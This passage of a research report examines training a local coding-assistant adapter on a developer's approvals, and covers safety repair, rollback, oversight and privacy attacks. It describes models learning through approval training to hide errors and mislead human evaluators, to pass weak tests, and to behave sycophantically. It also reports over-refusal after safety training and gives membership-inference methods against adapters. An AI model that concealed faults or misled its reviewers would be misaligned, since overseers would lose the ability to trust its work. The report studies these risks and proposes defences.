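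The reweighting that lets a policy gradient method use old suggestions is a partial remedy. It multiplies each verdict by the edit's probability under the new adapter divided by its probability under the old one. With enough data, the weighted average estimates the new adapter's acceptance rate, but a few large weights can again dominate. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, n decisions are only about as informative as n × exp(−s²) equally weighted ones. With s = 1, the 200 held-out decisions are equivalent to about 74. With s = 2, which small shifts in token probability can produce over a long edit, they are equivalent to fewer than 4.

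Reweighting also fails completely for edits that the old adapter never proposed, because the user never accepted or rejected them. Those edits may be the new adapter's best or its worst.

For code, the program can also restore the project to its state at the time of an old request, apply the new adapter's edit and run the project's tests to see whether the edit works. It can count the lines and functions the edit changes to see whether it is as short as the developer likes. These checks can't show whether the developer would accept the edit, so the update test includes a live trial in which the developer sees the new edits.

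### Repairing an adapter that fails

If an adapter fails to refuse harmful requests, the simplest repair is to retrain it with some safety examples, which pair such requests with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier evidence that having about 5 percent safety examples in the training data is often enough to get safe responses to about 95 percent of harmful prompts. For 800 decisions, that would be about 40 examples.

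But the choice of safety examples can matter more than the number. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 training examples, from either of two public datasets, and compared random examples with ones they selected. These are the attack success rates for Llama3-8B:

| Safety examples | Average over seven tasks | After training on code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 28.5% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 21.8% |
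| Aegis, selected | 4.3% | 15.0% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 65.9% |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7% | 22.7% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made the model far less safe than adding none, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to low-quality examples in that dataset. Their selection method picks requests where the model's own answer is furthest from a proper refusal. A simpler version also worked, since the model learned more from requests it had answered unsafely than from those it already refused. Task accuracy generally changed by less than about 2 points. The safety gains were smaller after training on code than on average, so the developer shouldn't count on the average gain.

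Too much refusal training makes an assistant refuse harmless requests. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on harmful prompts refused 32 to 36 percent of ordinary harmless ones. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts worded like attacks cut this to between 14 and 17 percent, but raised the attack success rate on one test from 2 or 3 percent to between 5 and 8 percent. The fixed set therefore needs harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request to kill a process.

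A reusable safety adapter avoids the need to retrain the personal adapter. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) makes one by weakening the safe behaviour of a copy of a safe model, then training an adapter to restore it. The method keeps the layers that react most strongly to harmful requests and adds the result to any later adapter for the same base model. For each new adapter, it adjusts only one number per layer, using a few safety examples.

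Across five models and four tasks, ordinary training raised the average attack success rate from 32.2 to 39.9 percent, and SafeGene lowered it to 28.4 percent. Task accuracy stayed at about 90 percent. For Qwen3-1.7B, a realistic size for a laptop, ordinary training raised the rate from 28.6 to 41.9 percent, and SafeGene lowered it to 32.6 percent, still above where it started. The tasks were all classification or short reasoning problems, and the experiments didn't measure refusals of harmless requests. Building the safety adapter took 3,000 safety examples, so the model's vendor is better suited to build it than the developer.

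The quickest repair to try is to scale down the personal adapter. The program replaces W + BA with W + cBA, where c = 1 gives the full adapter and c = 0 gives the base model. It can run the fixed set at c = 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and keep the largest value that passes. Safety may return suddenly at some value rather than gradually, because Qwen3-8B's safety collapsed suddenly during training. It is unclear how much of the developer's preferences the scaled adapter would keep, but testing it on the held-out decisions can give a rough estimate.

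The measured results are for selective versions of this idea. SafeLoRA removes the parts of an adapter that don't fit the difference between a safety-trained model and its untrained original. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training data | Version | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Ordinary LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| Maths | SafeLoRA, most accurate setting | 67.8% | 3.2% |
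| Maths | SafeLoRA, safest setting | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| Science | Ordinary LoRA | 74.1% | 3.6% |
| Science | SafeLoRA, most accurate setting | 69.9% | 6.7% |

On maths, SafeLoRA halved the harmful answers with almost no loss of accuracy. On science questions, its most accurate setting lowered accuracy and increased harmful answers. *CSULoRA* (2026) shrinks the less suitable parts instead of removing them, and it kept most of the training gains in tests with deliberately harmful data. Both methods rely on an estimate of which directions in the weights matter for safety, and the estimate may be wrong.

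The strength of a repair needs testing too. Seth and colleagues tried to repair a clinical assistant whose refusal rate on one benchmark had fallen from 87.0 to 57.5 percent. A full-strength patch to the weights lowered the refusal rate further, to 13.5 percent, and lowered medical accuracy from 50.6 to 20.7 percent. The same kind of patch at one-fifth strength raised the refusal rate to 72.0 percent and left accuracy at 50.0 percent. A repaired adapter has to go through the whole update test again, like any other new adapter.

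Scaling down is worth trying first because it takes no training. If that fails, the program can retrain with a lower learning rate and some well-chosen safety examples. If retraining also fails, the old adapter should stay in use while the log grows.

### Rolling back

Some faults will appear only after the new adapter is in use, so the developer needs a quick way to revert. Loading the old adapter restores the old behaviour exactly, and storing the last ten adapters takes only about 350 megabytes.

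Each saved adapter needs a record of the exact base model it works with, the log entries and settings that produced it, and its test results. SafeTune does something similar for whole models. It packages each one as a numbered version that users can roll back, and releases it only if it meets the safety thresholds.

The developer should be able to roll back with one command, without proving that anything is wrong. The program can also suggest a rollback when broken actions or undone edits rise sharply, or when acceptance drops by 20 points over a few days, since smaller drops are too likely to be chance.

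Decisions made while the faulty adapter was in use stay in the log after a rollback, and the next training run will learn from them unless the program checks the version field. Rejections of the faulty edits are useful examples, but accepts from that period are worth reviewing, especially if the fault was a false report that tests had passed. Rollback also leaves the faulty adapter on the disk, so a developer who wants to remove what it learned has to delete it separately.

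## What happens to the user's oversight when approvals become training data

The developer will roll back a faulty adapter only if they notice the fault, and the update test checks only for faults that somebody anticipated. The safeguard against other faults is the developer reading each edit before accepting it. Once the decision log is used for training, rejecting an edit keeps it out of the project and also makes similar edits less likely after the next training run. Accepting a faulty edit by mistake adds the fault to the project and records the edit in the log as a good example.

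The second effect is that the developer learns less from reviewing the assistant once it has trained on their reviews, just as a teacher learns less from an exam if the students have practised on the same questions. The evidence on how much less comes from hired evaluators, a laboratory study of programmers and records of public code reviews, but none of it follows a person reviewing a model trained on their own decisions.

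### Errors the developer sees and errors they miss

Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 edits, about five weeks of work. Of these, 100 have a visible error, such as a crash the first time the developer runs the program. Another 50 have a hidden error, such as code that catches a failure and discards it, so that the program seems to work. The developer accepts every correct edit and rejects 90 percent of the edits with visible errors and 10 percent of those with hidden errors. The last two columns show two possible results of training on those decisions.

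| Per 1,000 proposed edits | Before training | After, hidden errors unchanged | After, hidden errors up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Hidden errors | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Edits rejected | 95 | 14 | 18 |
| Acceptance rate | 90.5% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Flawed edits accepted | 55 | 46 | 82 |
| Flawed share of accepted edits | 6.1% | 4.7% | 8.4% |
| Share of flawed edits the developer catches | 63% | 23% | 18% |

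The middle case is roughly what supervised training would produce. The 905 accepted edits include 10 with visible errors and 45 with hidden ones. An adapter that copied this mix exactly would make visible errors in 1.1 percent of its edits and hidden errors in 5.0 percent. Training removes most of the errors that the developer notices but does not directly reduce the ones the developer misses.

In the bad case, 90 visible errors disappear, but 40 of them are only hidden. Code that used to crash on bad input now ignores it. The developer accepts all real fixes and 90 percent of these concealed faults, so the log favours real fixes only slightly. If concealing a fault is much easier for the base model than fixing it, training could easily produce a model that conceals faults.

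Both outcomes' acceptance rates look like a large improvement over 90.5 percent, and they differ by only 0.4 points. By the sample-size formula for comparing two adapters, the developer would need about 15,400 decisions on each to detect that difference reliably, or a year and a half of work with each one.

The developer is equally careful in all three columns but catches a much smaller share of the flaws after training, because most of the remaining flaws are the kind they miss. In the middle case this hardly matters, since fewer flaws get through overall. In the bad case, 82 flawed edits get into the project instead of 55, while the developer notices fewer flaws.

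### People judging trained models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. Williams and colleagues cite this human study alongside their simulation. One model answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Hired evaluators judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which. The 35 people judging answers had three minutes for each. The 10 students judging programs had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests.

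| Task | Source of the training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Model of earlier evaluators' judgements | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Model of Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case while correctness hardly changed. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators weren't putting in less effort.

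The programming reward resembles approval from a hurried reviewer. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing two simple tests. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made the evaluators depend more on testing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model misled people far less often.

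Later work has weakened the story-question results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could increase its reward only by sounding convincing. They reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and full stories, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. With the stories cut short again, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

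The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment. In the programming task, the training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming effect. That effect is based on only ten evaluators and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

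In a reply included in the LessWrong version, Wen's team say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose. They think this imitates realistic supervision, because people with limited time can't check a long article either.

The critics have the stronger argument when a company is deciding how to train a chatbot, because the company can give its reward model all the relevant facts. That remedy isn't available for a personal adapter. A developer who accepts a login fix without opening the file that contains the cause is judging with missing information, much as the reward model did in the original experiment. The rerun suggests that approval training can improve accuracy when the judge has the facts, while the original illustrates what can happen without them. Chandna and colleagues also limit their criticism to feedback from paid annotators, and they accept that training on users'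 own feedback creates an incentive to mislead and that this has already happened in products.

### Whether reviewers relax as the assistant improves

The worked example assumes that the developer keeps checking as carefully as before. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed coding agents' pull requests in public projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent and requests for changes halved. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest. Approval of pull requests written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

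Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the study. The drop in comments could also reflect better code, which gives a reviewer less to comment on. Workload may also have contributed, since the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

In the laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to do with a coding agent whose code quality was controlled. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the exercise's built-in checks in two, and passed those checks but contained a silent defect in two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result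 at 4 or 5 out of 5. Better programmers caught more silent defects, but people with more experience of coding agents did not.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that directly followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one. If visible failures do briefly make people read more closely, that is a problem for approval training, because it removes visible errors first. In the worked example, the developer goes from seeing four visible errors a day to two a week.

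Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a reason to expect less checking even from people who never get tired or bored. In their model, an AI assistant is wrong with probability p, and a worker who makes effort e catches a share q(e) of its errors at a personal cost c(e). Take their simple case, where q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, and pay the worker R for each correct output. The worker's expected payoff is

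R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2

which is highest at e = pR. If the assistant makes half as many errors, the worker makes half as much effort. Keeping effort constant would take pay that grows as 1/p. Yin and colleagues prove that cleverer payment rules don't escape the problem if they depend only on accuracy, because the required pay still grows without limit as errors become rare.

R can stand for what a correct edit is worth to the developer, though nobody pays them per edit. Some cutting back on review is then sensible, but the developer doesn't know p and sees only the errors they catch. After training, caught errors fall by 85 percent in the good case and 81 percent in the bad one, while the true number of flawed proposals falls by 60 percent and 33 percent. A developer who adjusts their review to the errors they catch will relax too much in both cases, and by more in the bad one. Trying hard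 doesn't fully solve this, since human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes in an analysis of how much AI output people can review.

### When only the user can see the model

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and Cursor noticed that its agent had begun asking questions to avoid making edits. Both companies could watch many users at once and change the model for all of them. With a local adapter, the vendor sees neither the edits nor the user's decisions and cannot recall an adapter that has drifted. If the vendor learns that approval training tends to make its base model hide errors, it can publish a warning and new test prompts, but each user has to run them.

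Every user also runs a different model. If a developer reports that the assistant discards error messages, others may reply that theirs doesn't, and both reports can be correct. Researchers who test the base model don't test the adapters built on it. Thousands of people who use a central model encounter the same fault and can discuss it, but a developer with a local adapter has to recognise the fault alone. The fault may well have got into the adapter because the developer didn't notice it earlier.

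Reading the adapter won't help the developer much. If their written profile contained the line "prefers code that doesn't show errors", they would probably notice and delete it. In an adapter, the same tendency is spread across 17.4 million numbers and shows only in the edits, as a missing error message.

### The case for a model that takes after its user

The essayist Gwern (2025) argues in *Guardian Angels* that control by vendors is the greater danger, because today's chatbots serve the companies that own them, and those companies have reasons to sell advertising and eventually to replace the user. Gwern proposes training a model on one person's writing, logs and corrections until it emulates that person's values and preferences, so that it does what they would have done, but more and better. Gwern also holds that nobody else should use the model to steer its user.

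Training on a user's decisions would change oversight in two ways. Corrections would alter the weights, so an hour spent correcting the model would prevent the same mistakes later. Gwern argues that this hour is wasted on a frozen model. The model would also handle routine choices itself and bring its user only a few hard, informative questions a day. Someone who answers five difficult questions is less likely to respond without thinking than someone who clicks through 200 approvals. Gwern doesn't want full autonomy, and thinks a model that never refers decisions to its user is untrustworthy.

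Unlike the developer's loop, the proposal learns mainly from what the user writes and corrects. A correction includes a better answer, whereas an accept records only approval. Gwern also calls local models a particularly dangerous temptation, because most people don't want to run servers. He expects the proposal's models to run instead on tamper-proof cloud machines whose software the user can verify, at more than $1,000 a month.

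Corrections still depend on the user noticing the error, though. Gwern would judge such a model solely by the user's judgment, using measures like how often they endorse its work and how much they edit its drafts. Both of the trained columns in the worked example would score excellently on those measures. A model that closely resembles its user may also share the user's blind spots. Gwern's answer is that the model should produce the user's kind of work at higher quality, but a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Guardian Angels* objects that this phrase hides nearly all of the alignment problem. Another commenter, who had tried fine-tuning models to match their own behaviour, found the results extremely sycophantic. A supporter reported the opposite experience and said they got the best help with thinking from models imitating particular people, though apparently through prompts more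 than training.

Local control has advantages that don't depend on Gwern's wider plan. The developer decides when training runs and which decisions count, and can undo the result without asking anyone. A vendor can change a central model overnight for its own reasons, as Meta did when it trained test chatbots to collect hearts. A bad adapter also harms mainly one person's work, while a bad central update affects every user. Learning from a user's choices doesn't have to produce unreadable weights, either. *Choice Vectors* (Watson et al., 2025) combines steering from a user's binary choices with a knowledge graph, which is meant to make the learned preferences easier to audit.

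So the developer does gain authority, but needs information to use it well. A developer who can reverse any update but sees a 98 percent acceptance rate has no obvious reason to reverse a particular one. Most useful oversight practices provide the missing information, though they take some time.

### Practices and what they cost

The easiest practice is to keep permission decisions out of training. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who review code carefully can therefore still be careless about permissions, which fits Anthropic's finding that users approve more than nine in ten permission prompts. Training on these approvals would also affect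 how the assistant writes its requests. If the developer tends to approve long commands without close review, the assistant could learn to put a risky step inside a long one. Leaving these decisions out of training loses little. The assistant will keep proposing a command the developer always refuses, but only until the developer writes a rule against it.

Auditing accepted work takes more effort and is more valuable. Each week the program could pick ten accepted edits at random, and the developer could read them slowly and test them. Random selection matters because the developer would otherwise pick edits that look suspicious and miss errors in edits that look fine. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an analysis by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, partly because of biased verification.

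In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught a silent defect. At that rate, ten audits a week would take nearly two hours. After a year, the developer would have about 500 audits, enough to measure a flaw rate of 6 percent to within about 2 points either way. That is just about enough to tell the good case from the bad one, but the process is far too slow for judging each new adapter, and the developer will miss some flaws even in an audit. Any flawed edit they find should go into the log as a rejected example. Apart from the few hidden errors that the developer catches in ordinary review, these are the only examples that train the adapter to avoid hidden errors.

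Planting known errors keeps the reviewer alert and measures how alert they are. Yin and colleagues propose a scheme in which the employer deliberately makes a fixed share of the AI's outputs wrong and pays a bonus for catching them. The worker's effort then depends on that share and the bonus rather than on how often the AI fails on its own. The developer's program could occasionally insert a fault the developer has corrected before, and reveal it right after the developer accepts or rejects the output.

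The catch rate for planted errors also gives an estimate of the real errors nobody found. If the developer catches 10 percent of planted hidden errors and has rejected 5 real ones, there were probably about 5/0.10 = 50 real ones in total. With 9 rejections the estimate would be 90, but counts this small vary a lot by chance, so the developer would need several thousand decisions before relying on the difference. Seeing the catch rate may also improve the developer's checking. Dissanayake's participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, though practice could explain some of the improvement. The drawbacks of planting errors are annoyance and a small risk that one reaches the project. The program must also keep decisions about planted errors out of the training data.

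Approvals haven't shaped the untuned base model, so it can serve as a comparison for the tuned model. The update test compares the two on fixed prompts. The program can also compare them on live work by generating the base model's edit for a sample of real requests, running the project's tests on both versions, and flagging cases where only the base model's edit passes. This roughly doubles the computing time for those requests. It finds only errors that training added, so it would miss the 50 hidden errors that the base model already made.

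The evidence for using a second model to find problems in the edits is discouraging. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who were given reviews written by a language model reported more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they reported did not rise and they saved no time. The second model is probably better used to write new tests, because the developer can run them.

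After each training run, the program should also show the developer what changed. It could list a dozen past requests for which the old and new adapters write different edits, with counts of how many edits discard an error or add a dependency. The list takes a few minutes to read and can give false comfort. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who used a new display of a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. The developer should use the list to decide what to test, and the program should calculate the counts itself instead of asking the assistant to describe its own changes.

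Finally, the developer needs an off switch that returns the assistant to the base model at once, and the assistant must not be able to operate it. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. The switch is easy to build, but using it removes every good habit along with the bad one, so a developer who has come to rely on the adapter will hesitate. Working without the adapter for one day every two weeks would make switching it off less drastic and would show what it contributes. Edits on that day would be clumsier and would bring back about four visible errors. Seeing those errors might also keep the developer reading closely, though no published study appears to have tested this.

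## What keeping the data on the machine protects, and what it does not

If training is local and the vendor never receives the developer's edits, the vendor cannot read, sell or lose them. But people and programs that can open the developer's files can still read the decision log, and anyone who gets a copy of the adapter can try to work out what data it was trained on. Researchers have mostly measured this second risk by attacking adapters they trained on public datasets. There appears to be no published study of an attack on an adapter trained on one person's live decisions.

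### Who might want the data

| Who | What they can reach | What local training changes |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's vendor | Telemetry, crash reports and anything else the application uploads | Keeps the log and the adapter off the vendor's servers, if the application uploads neither |
| An employer that manages the laptop | Potentially every file on it, and its backups | Nothing |
| Another user of the machine | The assistant's outputs, and any file with loose permissions | Nothing |
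| Malware running under the developer's account | Every file the developer can open | Nothing |
| Someone who receives a shared or backed-up adapter | The adapter's weights, and usually the public base model | Creates the risk, since without training there is no adapter |

The log is the most sensitive item because it holds the full text of requests, source files and edits. It also collects material that would otherwise be scattered across projects or no longer exist. An employer or malware that can open the log has no reason to attack the adapter. Attacks on adapters therefore matter mainly when the adapter leaves the machine without the log, as when the developer gives it to a colleague, posts it online or backs it up to a cloud service.

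Telemetry can still expose the user's data to the vendor. A count of accepted and rejected edits reveals little, but a crash report that includes the last prompt may contain a whole source file. Training on the laptop doesn't stop other parts of the program from using the network, so the developer has to check what the application sends.

An adapter file can also contain details about its training data. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a study of how to screen image adapters for illegal content, collected the metadata of 63,288 adapters from a sharing platform. About 21 percent came from software that writes details of the training images and the frequency of caption words into the file. A text adapter could include folder or project names in the same way, so the developer should strip the metadata before sharing the adapter.

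### How an adapter gives away its training data

Membership inference is an attack that works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker calculates a score S(x) for a text x and decides that x was in the data if

S(x) > τ

where τ is a threshold. A low threshold catches more of the real training records but also flags more texts that the model never trained on.

The simplest score uses the model's loss on the text, which is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. Training lowers the loss on the examples it uses, so a low loss is a sign of membership. But common text has a low loss under any model. The base model solves this problem for the attacker by serving as a comparison:

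S(x) = loss under the base model − loss with the adapter on

This is the log-ratio of the text divided by its number of tokens, the same quantity that preference tuning uses. Suppose the attacker tests two texts of 200 tokens:

| Text | Loss, base model | Loss, adapter on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard licence header, never in the log | 0.300 | 0.299 | 0.001 |
| The developer's login fix, in the log | 1.500 | 1.480 | 0.020 |

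The adapter's loss alone makes the licence header look far more like training data than the login fix. Comparing that loss with the base model's corrects for text that any model would predict well and leaves the change made by training. A threshold of 0.01 then separates the two texts. The attacker can usually find the right base model easily, because an adapter works only with the model it was trained on, and its file or description usually includes that model's name.

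### LoRA-Leak

In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tried fifteen membership inference attacks on LoRA adapters, where an earlier study had tried one and concluded that the training data was safe from membership inference. They made five of the fifteen by adding the base-model comparison to existing attacks. They trained rank-4 adapters for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights), Pythia (2.8 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion) on 8,000 to 10,000 examples each of news classification, chat conversations and medical exam questions. Each attack had to separate 512 training examples from 512 others of the same kind.

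Llama-2 was the most vulnerable of the three. The table shows the AUROC after three passes through the training data. AUROC is the chance that a random training example scores higher than a random example from outside the training data. The last two rows use the Min-K%++ attack, which scores a text using only the tokens that are least likely under the model.

| Attack on Llama-2 | News | Chat | Medical |
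|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.648 | 0.530 | 0.600 |
| Loss, compared with the base model | 0.705 | 0.583 | 0.609 |
| Min-K%++ alone | 0.735 | 0.687 | 0.689 |
| Min-K%++, compared with the base model | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |

The best attacks reached an AUROC of 0.643 to 0.721 on Pythia and 0.546 to 0.603 on GPT-2 XL. More training passes made every attack stronger, and after ten passes the best AUROC was close to 1. On the news task, the risk rose with model size up to about 1 billion weights and then fell, so a model that fits on a laptop is near the riskiest size. Storing the base model at 4 bits lowered the AUROC for Llama-2 by only 0.02 to 0.03.

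An attack with an AUROC of 0.775 can be weak evidence about any one record. If the scores of training records and other records follow bell curves of equal width, an attacker who accepts a 1 percent false positive rate identifies about 10 percent of the training records. An attacker who tests 1,000 edits, 10 of which were in the log, would correctly flag about one and wrongly flag about ten.

The attack is much stronger when it tests a whole collection of files rather than one. For example, an employer could test 100 of its files to find out whether a former employee's adapter learned from the company's code. Averaging 100 independent scores reduces the random variation by a factor of ten, so a difference that is hard to detect for one file becomes easy to detect for the set. The employer would also need similar files that were certainly not in the log, for comparison.

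### Attacks on preference data

A decision log holds the user's accept and reject decisions as well as text, and preference tuning leaves a clearer trace of its data than ordinary training does. In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) attacked LoRA models trained on pairs of better and worse answers. They scored each pair by dividing the trained model's probability for each answer by the reference model's, then subtracting the worse answer's ratio from the preferred answer's. For the short and sprawling login fixes in the earlier example, the ratios were 1.5 and 0.5, so the score is 1.0. A pair that had no effect on training would score about zero. DPO widens the gap between these two ratios, so the attack measures the quantity that training is meant to increase.

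The attack on a 7-billion-weight model trained with DPO on questions and answers from the programming site Stack Exchange had an AUROC of 0.80 for a preferred answer alone, 0.76 for a rejected one and 0.93 for the whole pair. When Feng and colleagues first trained a separate reward model on the pairs and used its scores to train the language model, the AUROC was about 0.52, little better than guessing. With DPO on pairs of film reviews, it was only 0.56. Feng and colleagues think this is because large models can already write positive reviews and so have little to memorise. A developer's preferences about their own code are probably closer to the Stack Exchange case.

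The experiment nearest in scale to a personal adapter had a similar result. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) used DPO to train rank-8 adapters on a 4-bit model with 2 billion weights. They had 1,000 pairs, but each run lasted 100 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and used no more than 100 different pairs, most of them probably once. The attack still separated the used pairs from unused ones with an AUROC of 0.804. A single light pass is therefore not enough to hide which pairs were used, though this result comes from only three runs.

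An attacker may already know both answers and want only the verdict. For example, a colleague might know that the assistant offered two versions of a performance review and want to learn which one the developer chose. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, point out that choices between answers to political or ethical questions can expose a person's beliefs or group membership. They used a DPO model to guess verdicts and measured how much more it improved their guesses on pairs it had trained on than on pairs it had never seen. The difference was 7 to 10 percentage points on three datasets. That is small for any one choice but adds up if the same belief shapes many choices.

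### Copying text out of an adapter

Detecting that a text was in the training data is much easier than getting the model to write it. The 200-token edit described at the start had a probability of about 7 in 10 billion under the base model. If training makes it nine times as likely, a membership attack may detect the change, but the assistant would still almost never write the whole edit by chance.

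Wang and Li (2025) found this pattern in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*. They trained GPT-2 models on scientific papers, generated 1,000 texts from each model with an almost blank prompt, and ran a plagiarism detector on the results. After full training on data that repeated each text 20 times, more than half of the outputs paraphrased a training text. With LoRA, the detector found almost nothing, even after ten training passes.

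An attacker who knows the beginning of a record has a better chance of extracting the rest than one who starts from a blank prompt. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, gave models the original prompts from their training data. They counted an example as memorised if the completion nearly matched the original and a model without that training didn't produce it. Some examples contained invented file paths with a person's name in them, and each path appeared about 15 times. The study covers fine-tuning in general rather than LoRA.

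| Training method | Ordinary code memorised | Personal file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 17.6% | 50% |
| Direct preference learning (IPO, a relative of DPO), 2 billion weights | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| The same, 7 billion weights | 19.5% | 0.6% |
| Through a separate reward model | 0.9% | 0% |

Supervised training produced by far the most repeated paths. This matters when a developer adds a supervised term to DPO, because the term improves results on edited drafts but also rewards the adapter for reproducing accepted text token by token. Training through a reward model leaks least, but it needs an extra model and many new outputs to score, so it is a poor fit for a laptop.

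### Guessing what kind of person trained it

Someone can learn the subject of an adapter's training data without having a particular text in mind. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters for a model with 0.8 billion weights on 18 public datasets from five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, languages other than English, and stories. Rane then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the domain of an adapter whose dataset was not used to train the classifier, a task where guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

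| What the classifier could use | Correct domain |
|---|---|
| Generated text | 64% |
| The model's internal activations | 61% |
| Summary statistics of the adapter's weights | 42% |

The text came from 200 neutral prompts, such as a request to describe a morning routine, and adding token probabilities didn't improve the result. Another user of the developer's machine could therefore learn something about the log by chatting with the assistant. The result for the weights is tentative, because its margin of error includes chance-level performance once it allows for related runs. Rane's weight statistics also discard much of what the weights contain, so another method might do better. *W2T* (2026), which reads adapter weights directly, warns that such methods could eventually support profiling of other people's adapters at scale.

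The classifier identified which of the 18 datasets an adapter was trained on at least 94 percent of the time. It did about as well when the adapters had trained on separately drawn samples, which barely overlapped for most of the datasets, so it relied more on the character of the dataset than on individual examples. If the same holds for people, someone with samples of several developers' work might be able to match an unlabelled adapter to its owner. Rane didn't test this, and telling medicine from code is far from inferring one developer's health or politics.

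### Other people's data in the log

Much of what the developer's assistant reads belongs to other people. A source file may contain a colleague's name and comments, a bug report may quote a customer's email, and a test database may hold real addresses. These people made no decisions about the assistant and probably don't know the log exists.

A developer's data can leak without an attacker. Suppose the developer works for two clients and accepts many edits that contain the first client's server address. The adapter may then fill in that address while the developer is working for the second client. If the developer doesn't notice, the address ends up in the second client's project. Keeping the training data and the adapter on the laptop doesn't prevent this, because the address leaves the laptop in the developer's own work.

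*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) shows that a model can leak training data with little prompting. Given 5,000 blank email headers, the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J produced 374 different addresses from the Enron emails, a public collection of company messages in its original training data. GPT-J learned those addresses in pretraining rather than through an adapter, so the result is weak evidence of how much an adapter would leak from a personal log. The study also warns that models invent plausible addresses, so a researcher has to check each one against the training data before counting it as a leak.

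The simplest protection is to keep a separate log and adapter for each client, since an adapter can't reproduce what it never trained on. This splits an already small number of decisions, so with two clients each log would take about twice as long to fill. A short written profile could still carry style habits from one client's work to another's, and the developer can check it for names.

### Ordinary defences and their price

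Encrypting the disk protects the log and the adapter if someone steals the laptop while it is switched off. It doesn't stop malware that runs while the developer is logged in, because the system decrypts files for any program with the developer's permissions. Encrypting the log separately, with a key that only the training program can use, reduces that risk, but it makes the program more complicated and the key could be lost. File permissions keep out other ordinary users but not an employer with administrator access, so the only reliable way to keep private work from an employer is to keep it off the employer's machine.

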